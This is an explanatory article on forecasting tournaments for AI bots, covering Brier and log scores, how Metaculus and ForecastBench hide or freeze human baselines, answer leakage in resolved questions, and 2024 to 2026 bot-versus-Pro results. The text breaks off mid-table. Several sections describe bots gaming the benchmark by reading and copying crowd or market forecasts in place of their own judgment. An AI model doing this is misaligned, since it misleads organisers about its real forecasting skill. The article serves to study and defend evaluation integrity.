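# Hidden community predictions and frozen baselines in forecasting tournaments for AI bots

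## How forecasts are scored and why the comparison forecast needs protecting

In a forecasting tournament, entrants assign probabilities to future events and earn scores once the outcomes are known. Since 2024 some organisers have run these tournaments for AI bots. The bots are programs, usually built on a large language model, that read a question, search the web for relevant news and submit a probability without human help. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, holds a bot tournament every four months, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark with a public leaderboard. To see how the bots do next to people, both organisations compare each bot with a baseline, which may be the pooled forecast of a human crowd, the price in a prediction market or the median forecast of a panel of experts.

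Comparing a bot's forecast with a baseline is informative only if the baseline is independent of the bot. A bot that can see the baseline can copy it, and a bot that takes part in the crowd or market that produces the baseline can shift it. Platforms therefore hide the crowd's forecast while bots submit, record it at a fixed moment, or do both.

### Questions, forecasts and crowds

A forecasting question asks about an outcome that anyone can later check, such as whether Brent crude oil will exceed 140 dollars a barrel before May 2022. Written criteria define in advance what counts as Yes. Forecasters can submit and revise their forecasts until the question closes, and an administrator later resolves it by comparing events with the criteria. Metaculus once asked whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021, and resolved the question No because the rate fell below 5% before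 then. If the facts remain unclear or a key assumption of the question fails, the platform voids the question and nobody gets a score.

Judging a forecaster's skill takes many questions, because one outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right. Events that a good forecaster puts at 70% should happen about seven times in ten.

There are two common ways to combine many opinions into one number. Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight, and calls it the community prediction. This is often more accurate than any individual forecaster, because people hold different pieces of information and their biases partly cancel (unless the whole group leans the same way). In a prediction market, people buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Anyone who thinks the event is more than 70% likely can buy at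 70 cents, which pushes the price up, so the price works as a rough probability. Traders who stake more money have more influence on the price, whereas a forecaster's influence on the median doesn't depend on money.

### The scores

Write $f$ for the forecast probability of Yes, and let $y$ be 1 if the question resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No. The Brier score is the squared miss:

$$\text{Brier} = (f - y)^2$$

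Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is Yes and 0.49 if it is No, while always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. These squared values are hard to read, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index for ForecastBench in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index subtracts the square root of the average Brier score from one and multiplies the result by 100. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always answering 50% scores 50.

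The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability $p$ that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened:

$$\text{log score} = \ln p$$

Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0. The scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not.

Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting an honest belief. Plenty of natural-looking rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that simply pays out the probability placed on the actual outcome. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will show a six. The honest forecast, 17%, earns 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% earns 0.80, so the rule pays people to exaggerate. Kučinskas and colleagues give the algebra for the equivalent rule that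 charges the plain distance between forecast and outcome. If the true chance is $q$, the expected charge is $q + f(1 - 2q)$. That is a straight line in $f$, so the cheapest forecast is always at one end: 0 when $q$ is below one half, 1 when it is above. Squaring the distance removes the problem, because the expected Brier score works out as

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 = q(1-q) + (f-q)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change $q(1-q)$, and the other term is zero only when $f = q$. The expected log score, $q \ln f + (1-q)\ln(1-f)$, is also highest when $f = q$.

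A proper scoring rule does not stop bots from copying the crowd, however. If a bot has seen the crowd's 70% forecast and has no better information of its own, it maximises its expected score by submitting 70%, which is also an honest report. Organisers who want to measure independent judgment therefore have to control what information bots can see, whichever proper rule they use.

Tournaments mostly rank people against each other, and for this Metaculus uses the peer score. With $N$ forecasters on a question, forecaster $i$ receives the average gap between their log score and everyone else's, times 100:

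$$\text{peer}_i = \frac{100}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\left(\ln p_i - \ln p_j\right)$$

The peer scores on a question add up to zero, but a forecast near the middle of the crowd still tends to score well. If two people forecast 60% and 80% and a third submits 70%, the third gains either way, earning +1.0 if the answer is Yes and +5.9 if it is No. This is an extreme case of a general pattern. The community prediction beats most of the forecasters who contribute to it, so, as Metaculus warns, copying it earns a decent score.

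The head-to-head score is a peer score with only two entrants. When Metaculus set out its method for comparing bots with humans in September 2024, it chose this measure, using only questions that both sides had answered, so that a strong bot would not suffer for joining late:

$$\text{head-to-head} = 100\left(\ln p_{\text{bot}} - \ln p_{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

Each of these scores can also come in a spot version. Metaculus normally averages a score over a question's whole life, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts for a twenty-fourth as much as one that stands for a day. If $S(t)$ is the score that the forecasts standing at time $t$ would earn, and the question runs from time 0 to its scheduled close at $T$, then

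$$\text{time-averaged} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,dt \qquad\qquad \text{spot} = S(t^*)$$

where $t^*$ is one moment set in advance. By default Metaculus sets it at the reveal time, when a hidden community prediction becomes visible.

### A crowd at 70%

Suppose the crowd's forecast is 70%. A bot that copies it scores 0 head to head, whatever happens. A bot that submits 80% scores $100\ln(0.8/0.7) = +13.4$ on a Yes and $100\ln(0.2/0.3) = -40.5$ on a No. If the true chance is 80%, the bolder bot averages

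$$0.8 \times 13.4 - 0.2 \times 40.5 = +2.6$$

If the crowd is right and the true chance is 70%, the same forecast averages −2.8. The bot breaks even at a true chance of about 75%, so its average score is positive roughly when the true chance is closer to its forecast than to the crowd's.

The average of +2.6 is small compared with the swings on single questions. A bot with this ten-point advantage over the crowd on every question would need about 280 independent questions before its average was two standard errors above zero. Real tournaments are often shorter. Partway through its first bot tournament, Metaculus had the equivalent of 47 independent questions for comparing its leading bot with the experts, and the 95% interval for that bot's average ran from −14 to +28. The copying bot's score has no variance because it ties on every question.

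So a bot that can see the baseline can copy it and score zero without any judgment, the same score as a bot that worked out 70% for itself. A weak bot that would otherwise lose ten points a question can raise its score to zero by reading a web page.

The other threat is that the bot's own forecast influences the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a plain average of ten forecasts, nine from people at 70% and one from the bot at 80%. The average is then 71%, so the organisers are partly comparing the bot with itself. Its gain on a Yes shrinks from 13.4 to 11.9 and its loss on a No from 40.5 to 37.2. One bot among hundreds of people would hardly move a median, but many bots built on the same model could. In a market, a single bot with enough money could buy until the price reached 80%, which would guarantee a tie with the baseline. In each case the bot's score moves towards zero, which understates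 both a good bot's lead and a bad bot's errors.

### Hiding and freezing

Hiding the community prediction limits the information available to a bot when it forecasts, and freezing the baseline fixes the forecast that organisers score the bot against. Tournaments often combine the two but can use either without the other.

ForecastBench freezes its baseline but does not hide it. On questions taken from markets and forecasting platforms, entrants receive a freeze value, which is the crowd or market forecast at the time the organisers built the question set. Entrants cannot change this number afterwards, but they can see it and easily copy it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes an AI forecasting system, calls the freeze value the most powerful single input for market questions. Submitting it unchanged gives a Brier Index of about 81.5.

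Metaculus's ordinary tournaments for people commonly hide the community prediction without freezing it. Many questions open with a period during which nobody can see it. Once it appears, anyone can copy it, and forecasters keep updating as news arrives. The time-averaged score covers this later period too, so people who forecast early, without seeing the community prediction, are still compared with a crowd that has newer information.

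In its first bot tournament, Metaculus hid the community prediction until the bots had answered, had the experts forecast in a separate private project, and compared only the forecasts standing when the community prediction was revealed. When a bot trades in an open market and is compared with that market's latest price, the baseline is neither hidden nor frozen.

Freezing the baseline also creates a problem if the bot forecasts at a different time. A bot that forecasts on Friday has four more days of news than a snapshot taken on Monday, which makes the snapshot easier to beat even if the bot never sees it.

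### Why the questions have to be live

Early research on forecasting with language models mostly avoided these complications by testing on questions that had already resolved. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, cites five earlier studies, all of which used fixed sets of resolved questions. With such questions, researchers can score a model immediately instead of waiting months for events to happen. The model has to forecast as if from some past date and can search only pages from before that date.

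The best-known result of this kind came in September 2024, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced the bot FiveThirtyNine in *AI forecasting bots incoming*. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, the bot reached 87.7% accuracy, plus or minus 1.4, against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. The center argued that crowds are mostly superhuman forecasters, and that the bot was therefore superhuman in a similar sense.

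Objections arrived within days. Accuracy here means the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, so 51% and 99% count the same, and the measure is not strictly proper. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* added that the result did not seem to replicate on other questions, and that the bot beat the crowd only after its forecasts, but not the crowd's, were statistically adjusted. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and declared the conflict of interest, but its points about three other papers are easy to check against the scoring rules. One paper counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. By that standard, the human crowd in the study, at 0.19, was equivalent to someone who answers 50% to everything. Another claimed near-parity with a Brier score of 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149, a gap that is large by the paper's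 own standard. The third compared market prices from 15 April 2024 with model forecasts from an unspecified later date, so the forecasts being compared were again made at different times.

A deeper problem with resolved questions is that their answers leak. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens. Sometimes a bot can deduce the answer. If it knows it is being graded in 2025, it can infer that the answer to "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" is No, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a Yes could not have resolved yet. More often the answer leaks through search, because websites update old pages without changing the date on them. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded search results for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were open, then reran the same queries after settlement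 with date filters on. For up to 92% of the questions, the later results effectively revealed the outcome.

Live questions prevent such leaks, because their outcomes do not exist yet. The bots also looked weaker on them. In the Metaculus tournament running when FiveThirtyNine appeared, a team of the best bots scored −11.3 head to head against the Pro Forecasters, experts paid by Metaculus to provide a benchmark, and the gap was statistically significant. The Pros are harder to beat than the Metaculus crowd, so this result does not directly refute the claim about FiveThirtyNine, but it suggests that "superhuman" was premature by a couple of years. The gap has since nearly closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the bot team, far too close to zero to tell which side was better. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*,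 from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from there. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

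Even when a question is live, the crowd's forecast may be available online. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a system that retrieves the relevant market price can trivially match the human standard. This mattered less when bots were losing by eleven points. The best bots now score close to zero, as would a bot that simply copied the crowd, so a tie is evidence of judgment only if the bots could not see the baseline before forecasting.

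## Hiding the crowd's forecast until bots have submitted

Metaculus opened its first bot tournament on 8 July 2024, with $30,000 in prizes and three more quarterly tournaments to follow. The bots competed with each other for the money, and Metaculus also wanted to compare the best of them with its ordinary users and its Pro Forecasters. Bots could undermine both the competition and the comparison by copying forecasts from people or other bots.

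### The rules of July 2024

The tournament had its own feed of questions, which anyone could read but only bot accounts could forecast on. Metaculus' *AI benchmarking warmup* (2024) states this rule for visitors to the practice questions. Any pooled forecast in the feed therefore came only from bots. If people forecast the same event, they did so on a separate copy of the question elsewhere on the site.

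Each day at 10:30 a.m. Eastern time, Metaculus opened five to ten yes-or-no questions, which closed 24 hours later. It showed no community prediction while they were open. In a bot-only feed, this mainly stops the bots from copying one another, and the incentive to copy would have been large. After the tournament in the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus announced that the recency-weighted community prediction would have come second. A bot that could read that number just before the close and resubmit it would therefore have beaten all but one of the 44 or so entrants, and the actual runner-up won $4,477.

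Bots had to submit through the Metaculus API, the interface programs use to exchange data with the site. An owner could start the program by hand each day but could not paste in forecasts. Owners could test their bots on closed questions, but they could not preview a bot's answer to an open question and then adjust the bot, because Metaculus counted that as having a human in the loop. These rules matter for comparing bots with people, because an owner who adjusts a bot's answers is submitting a human forecast as the bot's.

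Under spot scoring, only the forecast standing when the question closed counted. A time-averaged score would have penalised a bot for answering in the twentieth hour instead of the first, though timing has nothing to do with judgment. Spot scoring also gives Metaculus one forecast per bot per question, made by a known time, which it can compare with a human forecast. However, a bot that answers late in a 24-hour window has most of a day's more news than one that answers at the start.

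A forecast earned a score only if the bot also posted a written rationale as a comment. Rationales usually contain the forecast, and Metaculus' template prompt has the model end with its probability, so public comments would have revealed forecasts while the question was still open. Bots therefore posted their rationales as private notes, which Metaculus published after the question closed.

### Timing the questions that people also answer

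Some of the bots' questions came from the Quarterly Cup, Metaculus' regular tournament for human forecasters, where the community prediction becomes visible after some days.

Metaculus therefore opened the question in the Cup with the community prediction hidden, and revealed the prediction only after the bots' copy of the question had opened and closed. For the comparison, Metaculus used only the forecasts standing at the moment of the reveal. People had typically had one to three days to forecast by then.

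The Cup question stayed open afterwards, but the comparison excluded people's later revisions, since including them could have meant comparing a bot's July forecast with a crowd's August one. The method still favours people slightly, because the crowd can react to news that breaks after the question closes to bots and before the reveal. Metaculus' results reports do not give the length of that gap.

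Metaculus paid ten Pro Forecasters to forecast 100 of the bots' questions in a private project, also before the community prediction was available. If they had forecast in the Cup instead, their forecasts would have fed into the community prediction, and anyone could have read their comments. The project stayed hidden for the whole tournament, so the bots could not look up a Pro forecast even after a question had closed. The Pros could not see the bots' forecasts, but they could see each other's and discuss each question in the comments. The Pro baseline is therefore the median of ten forecasts that are not independent of one another.

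The fullest account of the Cup comparison covers the first quarter of 2025. That season 617 people forecast on 42 Cup questions, and Metaculus copied 27 of them into the bot tournament, again closing the bots' copies before the reveal. People had three to seven days to forecast. Metaculus calculated the crowd's forecast by giving equal weight to each participant's last forecast before the reveal, so this baseline differs a little from the community prediction, which gives more weight to recent forecasts. It compared the crowd with the ten bots that had scored best on other questions.

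The crowd won by 4.8 points per question. Metaculus published no confidence interval because the scores failed a normality test, and it called the result a weak indication. The lead could easily be luck if the Cup scores varied about as much as the bot team's scores against the Pros in the same quarter. Those scores had a standard deviation of roughly 53 points per question, judging by the published interval. With 27 questions, that would give a margin of error of about 21 points either way.

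### When a question comes round again

Hiding the crowd's forecast works only the first time Metaculus asks a question. Metaculus sometimes repeats a question, usually because enough has changed to make the answer interesting again, and by then everyone can read the forecasts from the earlier round. A bot can start from those earlier forecasts by people and other bots. If little has happened since, the old crowd forecast is nearly as good as the current one.

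Metaculus' answer was to make repeats count for less. A question has weight 1 the first time, 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third, and so on. If $s_k$ is a bot's score on question $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight, the bot's average is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Metaculus gave two reasons for giving repeated questions less weight. Doing well on a repeat may take less skill, because of the copying, and the outcomes of repeated questions tend to be correlated, so each adds less information about which bots forecast well. The weights would be lower if the second reason were the only one. Metaculus gives the example of 100 identical questions, which should get 1/100 each and count as one question in total. Under the rule for repeats, a question asked four times has a total weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1, because each new asking is partly a new test.

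The weights reduce the gain from copying but don't prevent it. Suppose a tournament has 40 new questions and 20 that are being asked for the second time, and a bot gains ten points on each repeated question by copying the old forecasts. Its average score rises by 3.3 points if all questions count equally and by 2.0 points if the repeats count half. A bot that researches a repeated question afresh also gets half credit, because the rule applies to every repeat regardless of how the bot made its forecast.

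A similar discount applies to groups of logically related questions, such as whether a quantity will exceed 0, 1 or 2. In a group of $N$, each question gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\log_2(N+1)}{N+1}$$

so three related questions count as half a question each. By late September 2024 about 40% of the questions in the first tournament had full weight, and the others had weights between 0.4 and 0.6. The choice made a visible difference to the rankings. One of Metaculus' own bots had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, and weighting moved it from 13th place to 6th. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus took swings of this size as a sign of how much noise remained even after a hundred questions.

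In later seasons, the weights applied only to questions that Pros did not answer, and every Pro question counted in full. In early 2025, staff picked the Pro questions by hand, partly to avoid related outcomes. Since the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus has drawn them at random from each week's bot questions, within scheduling limits. It does not state in its results reports whether repeated questions can be drawn. If one were drawn, it would expose the other bots' earlier forecasts, and perhaps the crowd's, but not the Pros' forecasts as long as their project stayed private.

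### The seasonal tournament in 2025 and 2026

The main change since 2024 has been to questions' opening hours. For the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus announced that questions in its *AI Forecasting Benchmark* would open at random times, some for only an hour or two, to make it harder for bot owners to step in. In practice, ten questions opened at a random hour each weekday and closed at the end of that hour. In the second quarter, Metaculus switched to opening one question every two hours, day and night, each for two hours.

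By spring 2026 the window had shrunk to 90 minutes. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (FutureEval is the new name for the whole benchmark), the Pros had three days for each question and the bots answered at the end of that period. This nearly removes the difference in news, because both sides stop at the same moment and no bot can have searched more than 90 minutes before the close. Only a Pro who forecast on the first day and did not come back would have stale information.

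Bots still submit through the API, using an access token that their owner copies from the site. In its 2024 notes for programmers, Metaculus listed the community prediction among the data attached to each question, under the name "recency_weighted". That field must also be empty while a question is blind, or bots could fetch the prediction that the web page hides. Bots must still forecast without a human in the loop and post a comment with each forecast. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* adds that owners must let Metaculus staff inspect their code.

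The rules are less clear for questions that Metaculus takes from its main site. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* said that most spring questions would come from the regular feed, so that bots could be compared with the community prediction. For the summer season, which began on 18 May, Metaculus (2026) described a mix of purpose-written questions and questions from the main site. Neither announcement gives a reveal time or confirms that the community prediction on the original question is still hidden when the bots answer their copy. The method section of the spring results report states that Metaculus hid the Pros' and the bots' forecasts, but not whether it hid the community prediction on imported questions. The report's headline findings include no score against the community prediction.

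For the Cup questions of 2024 and early 2025, there is a public statement that the bots finished before the community prediction was revealed. Neither the announcements nor the spring report says this about the imported questions of 2026. Metaculus may well have kept to the old practice, but ordinary questions can stay open long after their community prediction appears, and importing one at that stage would let a bot read the crowd's forecast from the original. To establish that a comparison between 2026 bots and the community prediction was blind, we would need to know when each question was imported and when the community prediction appeared on the original.

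### MiniBench and the model leaderboard

FutureEval has two other parts, and the seasonal tournament's safeguards do not automatically carry over to them.

MiniBench is a series of two-week tournaments, each with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. Software writes and resolves the questions using public data such as economic statistics, share prices and Google search trends. Metaculus runs MiniBench to give bot builders quick feedback. In its announcements, it doesn't mention Pro Forecasters, a human crowd answering the same questions, opening hours or reveal times. Without a human baseline, the remaining risk is that bots copy each other, which would distort their ranking but could not produce a false claim about how bots compare with people.

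The model leaderboard does show lines for human performance. Metaculus runs all the major models, with one simple fixed prompt, on most of the open questions on its site. It converts head-to-head results into a skill score, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, set at zero. It counts only forecasts from a model's first year of forecasting, since models get worse as their training data ages. Metaculus calculates the lines for the Pros and the community from all questions that both people and bots have answered since the first model began forecasting.

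Many open questions already display their community prediction, so timing alone does not hide it from these models. The prompt includes the question, background, resolution criteria, a news summary and the date, but not the community prediction. The news summary could still mention a forecast that a journalist had quoted, and Metaculus does not state on the benchmark's page whether it filters these out. Metaculus calls the benchmark "guaranteed leak-proof" because nobody yet knows the outcomes, but this does not prevent a model from reading the crowd's forecast. Comparisons of a model with the community prediction therefore deserve more caution than comparisons with the Pros, whose forecasts no model could have found.

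### Six seasons against the Pros

Metaculus has always used the head-to-head score to compare bots with Pros. The score compares the median forecast of a bot team with the median forecast of the Pros, except on numeric questions, where Metaculus averages the distributions. Negative scores mean that the Pros did better.

| Season | Questions compared | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Yes-or-no questions only |
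|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 100 planned | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | – | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Q2 2025 | 93 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | −14.8 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | −2.5 |
| Summer 2026 | – | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | – |

Metaculus' later reports repeat the scores for the first two seasons without question counts, and they list no Pro comparison for autumn 2025. The interval for summer 2026 is an estimate based on the two-sided p-value of 0.935 in Wilson's results, published on 1 December 2026. That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points.

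Suppose the Pros give a 70% chance to an event that then happens. A bot that gave it about 57% scores −20, and a bot that gave it just over 69% scores −1.25.

The apparent decline during 2025 is partly due to a change in question types. Both 2024 tournaments used only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025, and the bots did very poorly on multiple choice, scoring −37.5 on 24 questions in the first quarter. On yes-or-no questions alone, they stayed between about −9 and −15 until 2026. Metaculus also suspected that the Pros had improved with practice as a team. It could not identify a trend over the first four seasons because the intervals, at 20 points wide, were too wide to show one.

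The jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much larger than the noise. The two intervals are far apart, and the bots improved on all three types of question. They came out ahead by 3.5 points on the numeric questions, though there were only 27 of those. Between spring and summer 2026, the bot team gained only one point, a change for which Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but less precise.

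Metaculus picks the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. With 173 bots in the spring tournament, a few would have beaten the Pros by luck, so picking those bots afterwards would not have shown skill. Including weaker bots would have lowered the team's score. In summer 2026, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the same Pros.

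The Pros' lead is clearer in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and in summer four did. Metaculus warns against relying on these rankings because the more entrants there are, the more likely it is that luck puts someone in the wrong place.

The Pros also beat the bot team on 64% of the spring questions. If each question had been a coin toss, a share that high would turn up in only about one in two hundred tournaments. But a team can win more questions without forecasting better. If events happen nine times in ten, and the Pros forecast 95% while the bots correctly forecast 90%, the Pros win nine questions out of ten by a little and lose the tenth by a lot, which puts the bots two points ahead on average. Something like this seems to have happened in spring, when many of the bots' wins were larger than the Pros' wins. The average score, which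 is the fairer measure, was close to even.

### What a near-tie under hiding can mean

The bot team cannot have reached a score near zero by copying the Pros, whose forecasts were kept in a private project until the tournament was over. Copying would also have produced a tie on every question, but the spring interval implies a typical gap of about 18 points on a single question, roughly the difference in score between forecasts of 70% and 58%. The same calculation gives about 42 points for the second quarter of 2025. The bots' forecasts were therefore usually closer to the Pros' on individual questions than before, so the improvement did not come only from errors cancelling out better.

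The bot team's near-tie with the Pros could have come from good reasoning or from reading some other good forecast. Hiding the Pros' forecasts doesn't stop bots from reading a prediction market with a similar question or a community prediction visible on the main site, and the 2024 rules allowed bots to use published forecasts of both kinds. A copied crowd forecast might do quite well against the Pros. No published result from these tournaments separates the bots that looked up such forecasts from those that did not, so the near-tie shows that the bot team's final forecasts were about as good as the Pros', but not how much of the forecasting the bots did themselves.

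A score near zero also doesn't establish that bots and Pros are equally good. The spring interval includes both a Pro lead of almost five points and a bot lead of more than two, and Metaculus cautions against calling the result a tie. The result covers only questions that resolve within a few months.

The API has two smaller effects on numeric questions. It rejects forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's range, which prevents the bots' worst errors, though the website does the same for people. It also lets a bot submit a distribution with a spike at every whole number, which a person would have to draw by hand. This improves the bot's score when the answer must be a whole number, and Metaculus converts such questions to another format when it notices bots doing this.

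The Pros may be using AI. When they pulled ahead in 2025, Metaculus named better AI research tools as one possible reason, although the Pros it asked gave more credit to learning to work as a team. The private project keeps each side from seeing the other's forecasts, but it doesn't stop Pros from consulting the same language models that the bots run on. If they do, the bots are competing against people with AI help, and some of the agreement between the two teams may come from the models they share.

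## Stopping the crowd's forecast from arriving by other routes

Even when a tournament hides the crowd's forecast, its bots may find a similar one elsewhere. Metaculus allowed this in 2024, when bots could use anything generally available to human forecasters, including published forecasts. A bot could therefore look up a probability on a prediction market, although its owner was not allowed to suggest one.

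It is unclear whether this permission still stands. Metaculus did not mention outside forecasts in its basic rules for spring 2026 or in its summer announcement. The full competition rules are on a separate resources page and may well still include the permission. Unless Metaculus states otherwise, it is safest to assume that bots in 2026 could look up any public forecast.

### From an identical question to a futures price

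The most direct route is through another site that asks the same question. In spring 2026 Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March, the kind of event that prediction markets also cover. A bot can search for the title, read the market price and submit it as its forecast. The price may not match the Metaculus question exactly, because two sites can word the same question differently. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 traders could not agree whether the United States had "invaded" Venezuela, so a price on that event depended partly on how the word would be interpreted.

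A bot can use a little arithmetic to turn a market's forecast on a near-duplicate question into its own. Suppose a tournament asks in January whether a company will file by the end of March, and a market puts the chance of a filing by the end of June at 36%. The chance of a filing by the end of March can't be higher than that. If the risk is the same in each quarter, the chance of no filing in one quarter is $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$, which gives a forecast of 20% for March. Most of the information in that forecast comes from the market.

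News articles also quote odds. Before the Federal Reserve's meeting in January 2026, Fortune reported that 99% of traders on Kalshi, a US prediction market, expected no change in interest rates. A bot that reads this article gets the market's forecast without visiting Kalshi.

The least direct route is through ordinary financial prices. CME Group, a Chicago exchange, publishes a tool called FedWatch that turns the prices of interest-rate futures into probabilities for each Fed decision. In the simplest case, traders expect either no change or a quarter-point cut, and the new rate applies for the whole month that the contract covers. Then

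$$P(\text{cut}) = \frac{r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{implied}}}{0.25}$$

where $r_{\text{now}}$ is the current rate and $r_{\text{implied}}$ is the average rate implied by the futures price, both in percent. If the current rate is 3.75% and the futures imply 3.70%, the chance of a cut is 20%.

Blocking prediction markets may therefore achieve little on Fed questions. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed*, Polymarket, another prediction market, simply tracked the CME's pricing before the Fed's December meeting. But the two sometimes differ. Before Kevin Warsh's first meeting as Fed chair, Weiss Ratings' *How the Prediction Markets Offer an Investment Edge the Pollsters Often Don’t* reported a 60% chance of a rate rise by December on the CME's FedWatch and a 37% chance on Polymarket, so a bot that found both would still have had to choose between them.

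Organisers also have to decide which of these sources count as the crowd's forecast. Few people would object to an economist consulting interest-rate futures, and a bot that ignored them would forecast worse. But a bot that looks up the tournament's own question on Polymarket can copy the market's probability instead of making its own forecast. Near-duplicate questions and quoted odds fall in between, so a rule against "using crowd forecasts" is unclear unless the organiser says which of these sources it covers.

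### The Financial Times test

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that in July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, the market and a group of superforecasters on the Fed's rate decisions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it benefits if the AI looks derivative.

The newspaper ran the AI on past meetings since November 2024, with controls to keep out later knowledge. The AI did about as well as the market. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it had listed FedWatch and Polymarket as anchors for its "outside view", the starting estimate that a forecaster adjusts for the specifics of a case. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

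The tie alone does not show whether the AI copied the market. The rationales make it more likely that the AI relied on the market, though a language model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached a number. A second run without the trackers would have been more informative, but Good Judgment does not mention one. The sample is also small. The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so the test could have covered only about 14 decisions, and some of those were probably as predictable as the one in January 2026.

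The AI tied with the market on these questions, but forecasters can do better. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the Financial Times journalist Joel Suss, who found that superforecasters beat the market on Fed decisions in 2023 and 2024 and were still doing so in 2025.

An AI can read a market price and still discount it, so Good Judgment goes too far in arguing that an AI anchored to market trackers has to move whenever the market moves. By Good Judgment's own account, the AI was below 90% on a September 2025 cut when the market was in the low 90s. The AI wasn't repeating the price, though it was wrong to be less confident, since the cut came.

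### Original questions and blocked websites

One remedy is to write questions that no market has listed. Metaculus has its own writers for this, and they largely avoid the entertainment questions that are common on prediction markets. Bots then can't find an exact copy of a question on a market, but they can still find near-duplicates and financial prices. Original questions also take a lot of work to write well. In spring 2026, Metaculus had to void 30 of its 327 questions, although not all of those were original.

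A new question also has no crowd, so an organiser that wants a human baseline has to recruit forecasters for it.

Another remedy is to block prediction markets' websites. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) did this in *AIA Forecaster*, using a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents research a question separately and a supervisor reconciles their answers. Each night for a week in August 2025, they drew 250 questions from open prediction markets and ran the system on them with and without search, blocking the most popular markets' sites in both cases. The average squared gap between the system's forecast and the market price was 0.0910 without search and 0.0522 with it, or typical differences of about 30 and 23 percentage points.

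So search brought the forecasts closer to prices that the system was not supposed to see. Some of this may have come from odds quoted in news articles, but search also supplied a great deal of ordinary information. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the system's Brier score was 0.3609 without search, worse than always answering 50%, and 0.1002 with it. The market scored 0.1111. Better-informed forecasts should move towards a well-informed price even if nothing leaks, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Wholesale copying is unlikely, though, because a system that regularly found the price and submitted it would have been much closer to it than 23 points.

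Blocking works only if the organiser controls the bot's access to the web. Alur and colleagues had that control because they ran their own system, but entrants in Metaculus's tournament run their bots wherever they like and send in a forecast and a comment. The winner in spring 2026, GreeneiBot2, used the news service AskNews, two Perplexity search products, OpenAI's GPT-5 search, and a tool that took screenshots of pages linked from the question. Metaculus could ask entrants to block certain sites, but it would have to trust them to do it.

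### A closed news feed

An organiser that wants more control can give every bot the same articles and no other web access. Alur and colleagues mention a benchmark, Prophet Arena, that fixes the news sources this way. They object that this makes the task much easier, because finding the right information is a large part of forecasting.

Their own tests give some idea of how much accuracy a bot loses when it is limited to a fixed set of articles. On resolved ForecastBench questions, their system had a Brier score of 0.1230 without search. With the better of two search services, it scored 0.1174 when it had to write all its queries in advance and 0.1140 when it could write more after reading the first results. By these figures, more than a third of the benefit of search came from follow-up queries.

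The loss may be smaller for simple bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, and their scores were too close to rank reliably. But these were single-prompt bots, and the most successful entrants now do more elaborate research.

A closed feed can still contain the crowd's forecast. A filter that only blocked prediction markets' own sites would let through Fortune's article on the January meeting, so a person or program has to read the articles and remove the odds.

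### Checking what the bot read

The organiser could instruct the bot to ignore crowd forecasts, have a second language model check everything the bot retrieved, and rerun the question whenever the second model found a violation. The best available evidence on how well such a check works concerns a different leak, in which search results reveal the outcome of a past question. Alur and colleagues used a judge model to find such leaks, then examined 502 search results by hand.

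| | Contained a leak | Clean |
|---|---|---|
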